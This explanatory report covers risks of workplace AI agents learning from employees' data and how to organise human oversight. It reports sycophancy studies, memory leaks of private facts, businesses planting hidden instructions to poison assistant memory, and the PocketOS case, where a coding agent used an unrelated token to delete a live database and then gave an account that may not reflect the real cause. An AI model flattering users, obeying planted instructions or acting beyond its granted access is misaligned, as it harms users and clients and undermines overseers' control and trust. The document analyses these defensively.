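Approval is at least a verdict on a piece of work, whereas usage can rise because the agent does its job badly.

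Suppose the account manager can send one agent's report after three minutes, while another agent's report takes nine minutes and several rounds of correction. Over 20 reports, she spends one hour with the first agent and three with the second. A developer who rewarded time spent with the agent would favour the second.

Flattery can increase usage too. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people were more willing to return to the sycophantic chatbot, and the researchers warn that this gives developers little reason to reduce sycophancy. They measured only people's intentions, and the conversations were about personal conflicts, so the effect on office agents could be smaller. Employees who answer to clients, for example, may soon tire of an agent that praises every draft.

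A company can optimise for usage without training a model on usage data. If a product team repeatedly tests two versions and keeps whichever one people use more, it gradually selects for whatever brings people back. OpenAI's A/B tests before the GPT-4o update measured usage patterns as well as ratings, although OpenAI didn't say in its accounts how much weight it gave to usage.

Employers can create the same problem by setting targets for how much their staff use agents. The account manager then has a reason to give the agent reports she would write better herself, and to approve them quickly so she can hand over more. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing productivity targets that discourage careful review, such as targets for volume of output.

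Usage is still worth recording, because a sudden fall may mean that an agent has stopped being useful. A better target for the agency would be the number of reports per hour of the account manager's time that need no later correction. If one report in 20 from each agent needs correcting, the first agent scores 19 and the second about 6. Somebody would have to check a random sample of reports, or the agent could raise its score by making mistakes that nobody finds.

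## What are the risks of an agent learning from an employee's files, messages and habits?

A workplace agent can learn from much more than approvals and ratings. It may also read the employee's email, calendar and documents, follow her meetings, see what colleagues and clients write to her, and remember corrections she made months ago. This helps it do better work, but creates risks for her and for clients and colleagues who never chose to use the agent.

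### What the agent can draw on

An agent can have a large amount of material to learn from. Work IQ, the Microsoft system that supplies Copilot and Autopilot with context, covers emails, chats, meetings and files, as well as records from a company's customer and finance software. Microsoft's *What's new in Work IQ at Ignite 2026* (2026) adds that agents can use the transcript of a Teams meeting while people are still talking, and can respond to an event such as a new message without waiting for a request. According to Patton, Work IQ also learns about people's skills, whom they work with and for, and how quickly they communicate.

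Each source could improve the account manager's Friday reports, and each could also spoil one:

| Source | How it could help | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Email | The report answers a question the client asked on Tuesday | It repeats something another client said in confidence |
| Meetings | It follows up a promise she made on a call | It treats a passing idea as a promise |
| Business records | It uses the current budget | It reveals the agency's profit margin |
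| Colleagues' messages | It warns that new adverts will be late | It explains that the designer is ill |
| Past corrections | It leaves out small talk | It applies one client's exception to all 20 |

Microsoft argues that a model gives generic answers if it doesn't know a company's customers or past decisions. The GDPval tests support this, since GPT-5 did worse with shortened instructions.

Work IQ follows existing permissions, but the account manager is allowed to open everything about all 20 of her clients. Those permissions don't specify which facts the agent should include in which email.

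### Information in the wrong setting

In 2004, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a theory of privacy called contextual integrity. Under this theory, sharing information is appropriate when it follows the norms of the setting the information came from. To apply it, we ask who the information is about, who is passing it to whom, what kind of information it is, and on what terms the sender received it. The designer told the account manager about his illness so that she could plan around it. The client needs to know that the adverts will be late but doesn't need to know about the illness.

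In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI models follow such norms. They invented ten people, with an average of 147 facts about each, on subjects such as health, money and relationships. They gave a model all the facts about one person and asked it to write a message for a particular purpose, such as applying for a loan. Each person had about 46 of these tasks. In a typical task, the message needed about seven of the facts, and about 84 would have been inappropriate to include.

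GPT-5 labelled the facts in the roles of three people with different attitudes to privacy, from distrustful to relaxed. The researchers used only the labels on which all three agreed, so the test leaves out most borderline cases.

The violation rate is the share of a person's facts that the model disclosed where they didn't belong at least once across five attempts at every task. Completeness is the average share of necessary facts that the model included.

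| Model | Violation rate | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 43.9% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

A model could get a violation rate of zero by disclosing nothing, so the researchers also measured completeness. GPT-4o disclosed the fewest inappropriate facts but also left out the largest number of necessary ones.

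The violation rates measure the share of a person's facts that a model wrongly disclosed across all tasks, not the share of each message that was inappropriate. GPT-5 had wrongly disclosed 0.1% of a person's facts after one task and 9.6% after 40. The figure rose to 25.1% when the researchers ran each task five times, because the model disclosed different facts each time.

Small risks add up in the same way at work. If the chance of a leak is p per message, the chance of at least one leak in n messages is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, assuming leaks are independent. Suppose that in each report it sends, the account manager's agent has a 1 in 500 chance of telling one client something confidential about another. Over 1,000 reports a year, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%.

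The models usually picked the right subject but disclosed too much about it. When GPT-5 wrote to a university's financial aid office, it included 82% of the necessary financial facts and 14% of the unnecessary ones. Among the stranger mistakes, one message gave a company's HR department the case number of an employee's divorce, and another told a landlord that the tenant had lost her nursing licence.

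When told to be more careful, GPT-5 committed fewer violations but also left out more of what the recipient needed. Larger models did better up to a point. Letting a model reason before answering was more promising because it reduced violations with little loss of completeness, though the researchers tested this on only one pair of models. Violations also rose steadily as the memory held more facts that were inappropriate to share, so an agent that remembers more about a client could disclose more.

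These results point to a risk in the design, but they are not a forecast for current products. The researchers tested models from 2025 or earlier and gave them every fact, whereas Copilot tries to retrieve only relevant details. The facts were also about fictional people. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) criticises the published dataset because many of its memories make sense only alongside others and much of it is unlabelled. On the other hand, the violation rates leave out hints, because the automated grader counted a fact only if the message stated it in full.

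Newer models aren't necessarily safer. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) used the same benchmark and found that training a model further to be more helpful can make it worse at judging which memories to share. In one example, a model mentioned an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

### Growing agreement with the user

Models can learn to flatter people when trained on their ratings, but stored context can have a similar effect without retraining. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) asked 38 US students to use a chatbot for two weeks in place of their usual one. The students sent it an average of 90 messages each, on topics from coursework to recipes.

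The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum, whose readers had decided in each case that the person asking was in the wrong. Each dilemma ended with a question like "Was I wrong?" An answer counted as sycophantic only if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o classified the answers, and its labels matched the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

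The models answered with no background, with a student's full chat history, or with a short memory profile drawn from that history:

| Model | Sycophantic answers with no background | Change with chat history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
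| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For three of the five models, a brief profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the information in the profile. If they are right, developers could reduce the problem by changing how they tell a model to use its memory. The results for GPT 5.1 also suggest that the effect isn't inevitable.

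Knowing the user explained only part of the increase. When the researchers replaced a student's own conversations with long, unrelated ones, Llama 4 Scout's rate still rose by 15 points and Gemini's by nine. Llama's results are less reliable than the others because it produced gibberish with many of the longer histories, and the researchers excluded those cases.

They also asked two of the models to explain political topics and had the students rate how closely the explanations matched their own views. Chat history brought the explanations closer to a student's views only when the model could infer those views accurately.

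The effect may not be the same size for an account manager asking about advertising as for a student asking about a quarrel. But an agent that has inferred that the manager believes the video campaign is working could easily describe a 10% fall in sales as a seasonal dip. The agency could check for this by asking the agent the same question with personalisation on and off. The agent would also be safer remembering how she likes a report laid out than what she thinks of a campaign.

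### Memories that are wrong, old or somebody else's

An agent's memory can be wrong from the start. If a client asks for a short report during a busy product launch, the agent may conclude that this client always prefers short reports. The account manager can't easily see what the agent has left out of the next report, so it looks fine and she sends it. The agent may then take the short report in her sent mail as further evidence of the preference.

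Other memories are right at first but go out of date. Suppose the agent stores ten facts about each of the 20 clients, such as who approves the budget, and each fact has a 2% chance of becoming out of date in any month. After a year, about 22% of the facts (1 − 0.98¹²), or about 43 of the 200, will be wrong. Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) recommends checking that each retrieved memory is still relevant and up to date before the agent uses it.

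An agent can also spread an employee's bad habits to her colleagues. Copilot keeps personal memories with each user's account, but an agency might turn one employee's way of working into a shared skill, or let a whole team use one agent with its own memory. Suppose the account manager forgets to subtract refunds from her clients' sales. The mistake affects 1,000 reports a year if only she makes it, but could affect 10,000 if ten account managers rely on the same skill.

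Sharing also removes a useful check. If two account managers calculate sales differently, a client or manager who sees both reports may ask why, but if everyone makes the same mistake, the figures agree and the mistake is harder to notice.

There is little direct evidence of how often this happens in offices. The closest evidence is Shao and colleagues' experiment with the agent that learned to give refunds, but only one agent used that record of past ratings.

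### Instructions planted by outsiders

Outsiders can also try to plant information in an agent's memory. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes 50 different attempts that its security researchers found over 60 days. Businesses had hidden instructions for AI assistants in otherwise ordinary web features, mostly telling the assistant to remember the business as a trusted source. The 31 companies responsible were all legitimate businesses, including marketing agencies and one company that sells security products.

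Microsoft doesn't report how many of these attempts succeeded. Their effect varied between assistants, and some previously reported behaviours no longer worked when Microsoft tested them.

If an attempt succeeds, the assistant treats the planted instruction as the user's preference. Weeks later, the account manager might ask which advertising platform would suit a client and pass on a biased recommendation in her own name. She might not catch the bias even if she reviewed the answer carefully, because nothing in it would point to the web page that planted the instruction. Microsoft warns in its later guidance that memories usually change separately from the conversation with the user, which makes them hard for a person to supervise.

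Microsoft says it screens content for hidden instructions before Copilot stores it, and checks that explicit changes to memory match what the user asked for. Work IQ can also pass content through a separate model that has no access to tools, so hidden instructions in the content can't directly make that model send or change anything. These measures should help, but attackers will adapt to them.

### When the agent's records describe the employee

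The information that helps an agent write like an account manager also describes how she works. For example, it might record that she corrected 12 of the agent's 20 drafts last Friday and spent two hours doing so. Her supervisor could conclude that she is careful, that she is slow, or that the agent writes poor drafts.

An employee who thinks the record of her corrections might count against her has a reason to correct the agent's drafts less often or to edit them outside the agent. Her employer would then lose useful feedback and might send out more mistakes. Employers have a legitimate interest in knowing whether anyone reads the drafts, but they can learn a lot from team-wide figures without ranking individuals by how often they correct the agent.

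Employers will be more tempted to rank employees as products collect more of this information. Microsoft is previewing a part of Work IQ called Engage, which offers insights about people, teams and how work gets done. Microsoft also applies the same retention and investigation rules to Copilot's memories as to email, so an employer can search those memories.

### Meta's recording programme

In April 2026, Meta told employees that it would install software on its US staff's computers to capture mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, under a programme called the Model Capability Initiative. The software would run on a list of work-related apps and websites and take occasional screenshots, according to a Reuters report carried in Allwork.Space's *Meta To Track Employee Keystrokes, Mouse Movements To Train AI Models* (2026).

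LeadDev's *Meta is watching workers’ clicks and keystrokes to train AI* (2026) reports that Meta justified the tracking by saying that agents that help people with everyday computer tasks need real examples of how people use computers. This is a sensible technical argument, because finished documents don't show which menus someone opened or how they recovered from a mistake. A spokesperson said Meta would not use the data to assess performance.

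Staff also had reason to worry about their jobs. In a memo quoted in Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, described a future in which agents would "primarily do the work" and staff would direct and review it. TechRadar's *‘Simply by doing their daily work’* notes that the recording began just before reported layoffs.

More than 1,500 people had signed a staff petition at Meta by early June (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). Meta then let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption, but Hale thought the company was unlikely to grant every request (2026, *'We have heard your concerns'*).

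An employee can pause the recording before a planned call to a doctor, but the pause button is less useful when a colleague unexpectedly sends a message about his divorce. The colleague has no control over the recording on the employee's computer.

Meta paused the whole programme on 22 June after sensitive data from it became visible across the company, Washenko reported in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (2026). The programme was still suspended in mid-September, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Meta had promised to use the data only for training, but that promise couldn't protect staff from a mistake in how it stored the data.

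### Training a replacement

Whether such recordings lead to job losses depends on how much agents learn from them and what the employer does with the time saved. The account manager faces a similar risk on a smaller scale. After a year of corrections, her agency may have a good description of how to write her reports, including which clients hate surprises. The agency could then give her more interesting work, or give her clients to somebody it can pay less.

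An employee has less say over what an agent learns from her habits than over what she teaches a successor, because she usually knows when she is training someone and can decide what to explain. An employer can reply that it already owns the reports and the client records, and that experienced staff have always trained their successors. But if she expects to lose by teaching the agent, she may keep her most useful knowledge to herself, which would make the agent less useful and hurt the clients.

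When she leaves, her employer will usually decide what happens to Copilot's memories, because they come under the same rules as email. Her profile may mix things her employer needs, such as a client's preferred layout, with things it has little reason to keep, such as when she tends to be tired or how she words an apology.

The agency could ask her to move the client facts from the profile into handover notes and delete the rest before her last day. It should also stop the agent from writing in her name. Letting it keep writing in her style is harder to justify, because clients might believe they were still dealing with her.

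### What the law requires

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal information in an employee's messages and any profile that an agent builds from them. The employer needs a legal basis for using this information. Consent is rarely suitable, because an employee can't freely refuse her boss. Many employers instead rely on their legitimate interests, which they must weigh against the employee's.

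The employer must also tell staff what it collects and why, collect no more than it needs, and delete the data when that need ends. If the agency stored the account manager's corrections in order to improve client reports, it can't simply start using them in her appraisal. She can ask to see her data, have mistakes corrected and, in some circumstances, have it erased. Clients and colleagues who appear in her messages have these rights too.

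Under the GDPR, employers must assess the risks before they process personal data in a way that is likely to be high-risk, which often includes systematic monitoring of staff. Where appropriate, they must also seek the views of staff or their representatives. With some exceptions, the GDPR also protects people from fully automated decisions that seriously affect them, such as dismissal by software.

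A separate EU directive gives staff the right to be informed and consulted about decisions likely to substantially change how they work. Each country can apply this either to firms with at least 50 employees or to workplaces with at least 20, so a small agency may be exempt. Some countries go further, such as Germany, where an employer with a works council (an elected body that represents staff) needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance.

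The EU's AI Act, whose rules apply in stages, also requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work. Systems that evaluate employees' performance are generally high-risk. An agent that only drafts client reports normally isn't, but the agency could create a high-risk system by using AI to rate the account manager from the same records.

The United States has no general federal privacy law. Federal law restricts intercepting electronic communications, but it has exceptions for consent and some business uses, so employers often rely on a policy that staff accept when they join. New York requires employers to give new staff written notice of electronic monitoring.

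California goes further by letting staff at larger businesses ask to see, correct and delete their personal information, subject to exceptions. State regulations that took effect in January 2026 also require these businesses to assess the risks before they use automated processing to infer things such as job performance from systematic observation of employees.

US employers must bargain with a recognised union over working conditions, but only about 6% of private-sector employees belong to one. Most of the others have no general right to be consulted about a programme like Meta's, which is one plausible reason why Meta recorded only its US staff.

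### How well the safeguards work

Keeping each client's information separate is probably the best protection against leaks between clients, because it doesn't depend on the agent's judgement or the account manager's attention. The agency could set up a separate memory for each client and another for the account manager's general preferences. When the agent writes to a client, it would receive only that client's memory and the general one.

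Software outside the model has to enforce this. Microsoft warns that instructions to a model are not a reliable security boundary. The CIMemories results for cautious prompts are consistent with that warning. Work IQ lets administrators limit what each agent can reach. For example, they can prevent a sales agent from opening HR data. Separating memories achieves little if the agent can still search the account manager's whole mailbox.

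Separation also has drawbacks. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* points out that a memory can lose its meaning when it is stored apart from related ones. A note that "he prefers phone calls" is useless if the note identifying him is stored elsewhere. The agent might also fail to notice that the same fault on an advertising platform has affected six clients. And separation doesn't protect information about the designer's illness, which the agent could have learned while working for that client.

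Visible, editable memory lets the account manager correct wrong and planted memories, but only if she reads them. Checking 200 facts at ten seconds each takes 33 minutes, and she may soon start skimming. The agent could help by listing, beside each draft, the few memories it used. She would then see "prefers short reports" while reviewing a draft it had influenced. In November, Microsoft announced updates that show users more about how memory shapes Copilot's work.

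A reliable log of changes to Copilot's memory would help the agency trace a bad memory to its source, but Microsoft's documents conflict on whether one exists. Its guide to Copilot's memory says the audit log doesn't record these changes, while its June security guidance says Copilot logs them and security teams can search for them. An administrator can check by changing a test memory and looking for the entry in the log.

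Expiry dates limit how many memories are out of date. If the agent had to confirm or drop each client fact every three months, no more than about 6% of the 200 facts (1 − 0.98³), or 12, would be out of date at any time on average, compared with 43 after a year without checks. But confirming all 200 four times a year would add 800 approval requests a year. The agent could reduce this by dropping facts it hasn't used and asking only about those that would change a report. Expiry won't correct a memory that was wrong from the start if she confirms it without thinking.

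Limits on reuse protect the employee more than the client. The agency could promise not to use the account manager's corrections to appraise her or to train a model for other companies, and write this into its staff policy and its contract with the vendor. People could still break these promises, or the data could leak. The agency can limit the harm from either by storing less. For example, it could keep the instruction that a client wants costs on the first page, and delete the chat in which the account manager complained about that client.

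## How should an organisation arrange oversight, and who is accountable?

People can't check everything an agent does, so an employer has to decide which actions need a person's attention and who is accountable for the mistakes that get through. Treating every action alike works badly. If the account manager has to approve all 240 of her agent's steps every Friday, she will probably think no harder about emailing a client than about opening a spreadsheet.

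### Sorting actions by risk

An employer can sort actions by how much harm a mistake would do, how easily someone could undo it, and how different the action is from work the agent has already done well. A rough calculation shows why all three matter. Suppose a check takes three minutes and catches 60% of mistakes. On average, it saves time if:

chance of a mistake × 0.6 × cost of the mistake > 3 minutes

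If a routine action goes wrong 2% of the time, checking it is worthwhile only when a mistake would do more harm than losing 250 minutes of work. An error that could lose the client meets that threshold, but one that takes two hours to fix does not. If an unfamiliar action goes wrong 10% of the time, the threshold drops to 50 minutes. Making an action easy to undo reduces the harm from a mistake, so the check may no longer be worthwhile.

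Averages are a poor guide to disasters, so the agency should simply forbid some actions. For the client-report agent, the tiers might look like this:

| Tier | What belongs in it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic permission | Routine actions that can do little harm and are easy to undo | Collect this week's spending; search one client's emails; save a draft |
| Batch review | Routine actions that could do moderate harm | Send the ordinary Friday reports; store a client's preference in memory |
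| Prior approval | Actions that could do serious harm or that are new to the agent | Write to a new recipient; report a failed campaign; offer a discount |
| Prohibition | Actions with an unacceptable worst case, or that the agent doesn't need | Delete client records; open contracts; change its own permissions |

In a batch review, the account manager reviews a group of actions at a set time while the agent continues other work. When an action needs prior approval, the agent stops and asks about that action. Nobody can recall an email, so she has to review the batch of reports before the agent emails them. She can review stored preferences after the agent saves them, because she can still delete them.

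Anthropic sorts Claude Code's actions similarly in auto mode. The agent can freely read and search files, and it can edit files inside the project because developers can review and reverse those edits. An AI model decides whether to allow most other actions, such as running commands or changing files elsewhere. An office should be more careful about what an agent can read, since an agent that has opened one client's contract could repeat its terms to another client.

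An action's tier should change with experience. The agency might require prior approval for a new client's first five reports, then move that client to batch review. It should tighten the rules again after a major update to the agent, because the old track record may no longer apply. The agency also needs limits on totals, because a client would be annoyed to get 50 emails in one day even if each one was harmless.

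### Limits that work without a reviewer

Approval rules are ineffective if an agent can act without triggering them. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion in a post the next day (lifeof_jer, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*).

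The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when its credentials failed to match. According to The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds*, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It searched the code and found a Railway access token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token only to manage web domains, but the token also let the agent delete data.

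A single request took nine seconds to delete the database and the backups stored with it. The disruption lasted 30 hours, and PocketOS's customers had to reconstruct bookings by hand. Railway later helped recover the data and improved its safeguards, according to the AI Incident Database.

Someone watching the agent would have had nine seconds to notice the problem and stop it. Requiring approval might not have helped much either, because a reviewer who thought the volume belonged to the test environment could easily have approved the deletion. A token that could only manage domains would have prevented the deletion whatever the agent tried. Backups that the same token couldn't delete would have limited the damage, as would a rule delaying every deletion by a day.

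Written rules did not stop the agent. Crane says that when it was asked to explain itself, it listed the safety rules it had broken. He calls this a confession, but a model can write a plausible explanation of a mistake that doesn't give the real cause. Anthropic's incident log includes a similar case, in which an agent met a login error and began searching files for other credentials. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes enforcing limits in the surrounding software, so that they don't depend on the agent following its rules.

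Most of the public detail about PocketOS comes from Crane, who largely blames his suppliers. His company also left a powerful token where the agent could find it. The account manager's agency could make the same mistake by keeping an administrator's password in a shared spreadsheet.

### How much one reviewer can check

Suppose the account manager has an hour for review every Friday. Checking the source data, the draft and the recipient takes nine minutes per report, so she can fully check only six of the 20. If software checks the figures and the addresses, she can spend three minutes reading each draft and finish all 20.

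But if four reports need the full nine minutes, they take 36 minutes and leave her 90 seconds for each of the other 16. She could skim all 16, or choose eight at random and read them properly. A random sample would give the agency a better idea of how good the agent's work is, but the other eight would go out unread. If the agency isn't comfortable with that, it needs to give her more time or the agent less work.

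Employers can easily overlook this limit because an agent's output can grow without anyone hiring another reviewer. If the agency takes on ten more clients and still allows her an hour to review the reports, she has two minutes for each instead of three. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) includes oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the ways that systems of several agents can fail. The agency could prevent a milder version of this problem by capping how many drafts the agent may put in her queue.

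### Estimating missed errors

To find out how many mistakes reviewers miss, an organisation can plant some itself. Suppose the agency plants 20 errors over ten weeks in the 2,000 reports that its ten account managers review. They catch 12 of the planted errors, or 60%, and also find 30 real ones. If they catch the same share of both, the number of real errors was about:

30 / 0.6 = 50

About 20 real errors therefore reached clients. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking some fish and checking what share of a later catch is marked.

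Twenty planted errors give only a rough estimate. The 95% interval for the catch rate is about 36% to 81%, so the plausible number of real errors is between 37 (30/0.81) and 83 (30/0.36). With 100 planted errors and 60 caught, the range for real errors would narrow to 43–60.

All of this assumes that planted and real errors are equally hard to spot, which may well be false. Suppose the reviewers caught nine of ten planted wrong totals but only three of ten planted promises that the agency couldn't keep. The overall rate is still 60%. If the 30 real errors they found were 18 wrong totals and 12 promises, a better estimate of the total number of real errors is 18/0.9 + 12/0.3 = 60. The agency should therefore base planted errors on mistakes that clients have reported, and calculate the rate separately for each type when it has enough planted errors of that type.

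Software also has to remove every planted error before the report goes out, whether or not the reviewer notices it. Afterwards, the agency should show her what she missed so she can learn from it.

### Letting software approve actions

An AI model can take over some approvals, as in Claude Code's auto mode, which blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in Anthropic's tests. At that rate, the account manager's agent would be wrongly blocked about once every Friday.

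Its 17% miss rate for overreaching actions is much less certain, because nine misses out of 52 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 8% to 30%. The test cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they leave out overreach that nobody noticed. The agency could reasonably use something similar for routine actions and still require a person's approval before sending a client bad news.

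### Helping reviewers pay attention

Mitchell and colleagues collect remedies for poor oversight into six groups. The evidence for them varies a lot, and little of it comes from people supervising agents at work:

| Group | Examples | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Record a view before seeing the agent's; choose when to see its answer; say what evidence would change your mind | Partly. Experiments support the first two for AI advice, but not yet for agents |
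| Decision design | Limit what needs approval; review related actions together; have software check facts first | Partly. Anthropic tested automated approval, but user-written permission rules brought no clear benefit in Yan's simulation |
| Behavioural monitoring | Track review times and rejections; plant errors; audit old decisions | Partly. Planted errors measure catch rates in experiments, but tracking whether reviewers ask for evidence is a new proposal |
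| Training and exercises | Do some work without the agent; practise judging its output; learn to notice fading attention | Partly. Feedback on missed defects preceded better results in a short coding experiment |
| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, rotation and shifts | Little direct evidence for agents |
| Role design | Choose expert reviewers; keep them separate from people who gain from approval; reward careful review | Little direct evidence for agents |

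Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several of these measures. They point out that breaks, rotation, audits and planted errors can still help when a reviewer is tired, because they don't depend on her judgement at that moment.

Choosing an independent reviewer can conflict with choosing one who knows the work. An account manager at an agency benefits when her reports go out on time, so there is reason to have someone else approve them, but she also knows which client hates surprises. The agency could leave tone and emphasis to her and have a colleague check the figures in a random sample of reports.

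The best-known test of strategic friction is *To Trust or to Think* by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021). Its experiment, with 199 people, compared three ways of making people think before relying on an AI's suggestion. Some participants made their own decision first and could change it after seeing the suggestion, some had to wait for the suggestion, and others had to ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance on the AI compared with simply showing a suggestion and an explanation.

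People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. An employer that chose its review software by user satisfaction might therefore reject the version that worked best. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't.

The account manager could try this by checking each client's figures and writing "good week" or "poor week" before she opens the draft. At 30 seconds per client, this adds ten minutes to her Friday. It should make her less likely to accept the agent's description of a poor week as "solid". But the participants in the experiment made single decisions with an AI adviser, and nobody knows whether she would still do it honestly after six months.

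### Is monitoring reviewers a form of surveillance?

Mitchell and colleagues agree that it is. Records of how long a reviewer spends on each draft could be used in her appraisal. They also warn of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being useful once people have a reason to aim for it. If the agency judges the account manager by review time, she can leave a draft open without reading it.

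Still, an employer that tells its clients a person checks every report should know whether the checks work. Otherwise, the account manager may take the blame for mistakes that the system gave her no realistic chance of catching. Testing her with planted errors is less intrusive than recording everything on her screen, and she can do well on the test mainly by finding errors.

Scores from 20 planted errors are also too imprecise to rank individuals. Someone who catches 60% of errors on average will usually catch between eight and 16 out of 20, so one account manager could score twice as high as an equally good colleague by luck. If the agency combines the results of ten people with 20 planted errors each, a 60% catch rate has an interval of about 53% to 67%. That is precise enough to show whether the arrangement is working, without ranking anyone.

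The agency should tell staff that it plants errors, report only team results to managers and keep individual results out of appraisals, within the limits of privacy law. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missed errors could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. If only the reviewer sees her individual results and she can ask for any of these, the monitoring is much easier to justify.

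### Calling an agent an employee

Some companies give agents names, job titles and a place on the organisation chart. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in HR and finance, 23% of whom said their organisation listed AI agents on its organisation or workflow charts. At one manager's company, staff would ask why an agent called Kevin had made a mistake (Krass, *Adding AI to the Org Chart*).

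Wiles and colleagues then ran an experiment in January 2026. The final analysis included 813 of the managers. Each had 20 minutes to review five documents with planted errors, which were job descriptions for HR managers and budgets for finance managers. The researchers told some managers that they had used an AI tool to draft the documents, others that the author was "ALEX-3", an AI employee they supervised, and the rest that the author was a human employee called Alex. The documents were otherwise identical.

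Managers in the AI-tool group caught about 41% of the planted errors, close to the 39% of silent defects that programmers fixed in the coding experiment. Across all the managers, calling the author an AI employee had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome. But it did seem to matter to managers whose organisations already had agents on their charts:

| Managers with AI agents on their charts | Told "AI tool" | Change when told "AI employee" |
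|---|---|---|
| Review accuracy, from 0 to 1 | 0.44 | −0.07 |
| Asked for another reviewer when this could cost them money | 50% | +22 points |
| Responsibility they assigned to themselves | 51% | −9 points |
| Responsibility they assigned to the AI | 19% | +8 points |

The accuracy score combines the share of errors that managers caught with the share of their corrections that were right. The drop of 0.07 is about 16%. Dunham (2026) reported that figure in *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* when a newer version of the study came out in July.

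This evidence is only suggestive. If 23% of the 813 were in this subgroup, each of the three groups had only about 60 such managers. The evidence for a difference between managers with and without agents on their charts was strongest for requests for another reviewer (p < 0.01), weaker for accuracy (p < 0.05) and weakest for responsibility (p < 0.1). The study's public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), doesn't mention this comparison, though the detailed analysis plan isn't public. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) summarises the result as 18% fewer errors found, without mentioning that it applied only to a subgroup.

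The extra requests for review help only if both reviewers still read carefully. If two reviewers each catch 60% of errors independently, together they catch 84% (1 − 0.4²). If each relies on the other and catches only 37%, together they catch about 60%, which is no better than one careful reviewer.

An agency can easily avoid the risk by calling its agent a tool and naming a person responsible for it. Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2026) that "some human person has to be responsible for that process", because nobody can fire software or give it a meaningful performance review.

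### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act sets detailed oversight duties only for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the rule for the companies that develop them. They must design a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures that suit its risks, autonomy and setting. The people who oversee it must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
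- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- interrupt the system and bring it safely to a halt.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the system's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither Article 26 nor Article 14 sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. Article 14's requirement to make reviewers aware of automation bias is also much weaker than a requirement to show that they can resist it.

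Most ordinary office agents, including the client-report agent, fall outside these rules. Whether the rules apply depends on the system's purpose and how the deployer uses it. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, contrasts a chatbot that answers employees' general questions with one that ranks job applicants.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in July *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, partly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. According to Data Protection Report (2026), the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into certain regulated products.

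Even though its agent isn't high-risk, the agency, like other organisations that use AI, must already take measures to support the AI literacy of staff who work with it. The original Act required organisations to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, but the amendment softened this. The agency could sensibly comply by teaching the account manager what kinds of mistake her agent makes.

### When an approver has real authority

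Wiles and colleagues use the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority. Formal authority is the right to make a decision, while real authority is effective control over it, which often belongs to whoever has the information. An approve button gives the account manager formal authority, but she has real authority only if she can see where the figures came from, has time to check them, understands them, and can refuse to send a report without being punished for the delay.

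Without these, she mainly absorbs blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that takes the force of a crash. The company can say that a person approved the report, although she had little control over what went out.

A fairer arrangement gives responsibility to whoever could have prevented the mistake:

| What went wrong | Who should answer for it inside the agency |
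|---|---|
| The account manager had the figures and enough time, but approved a wrong total | The account manager |
| She approved it because she had six seconds per report | The manager who set her workload |
| The agent sent it on auto-approve, and she never saw it | Whoever turned that setting on |
| The agent deleted client records it should never have been able to reach | Whoever gave it access |

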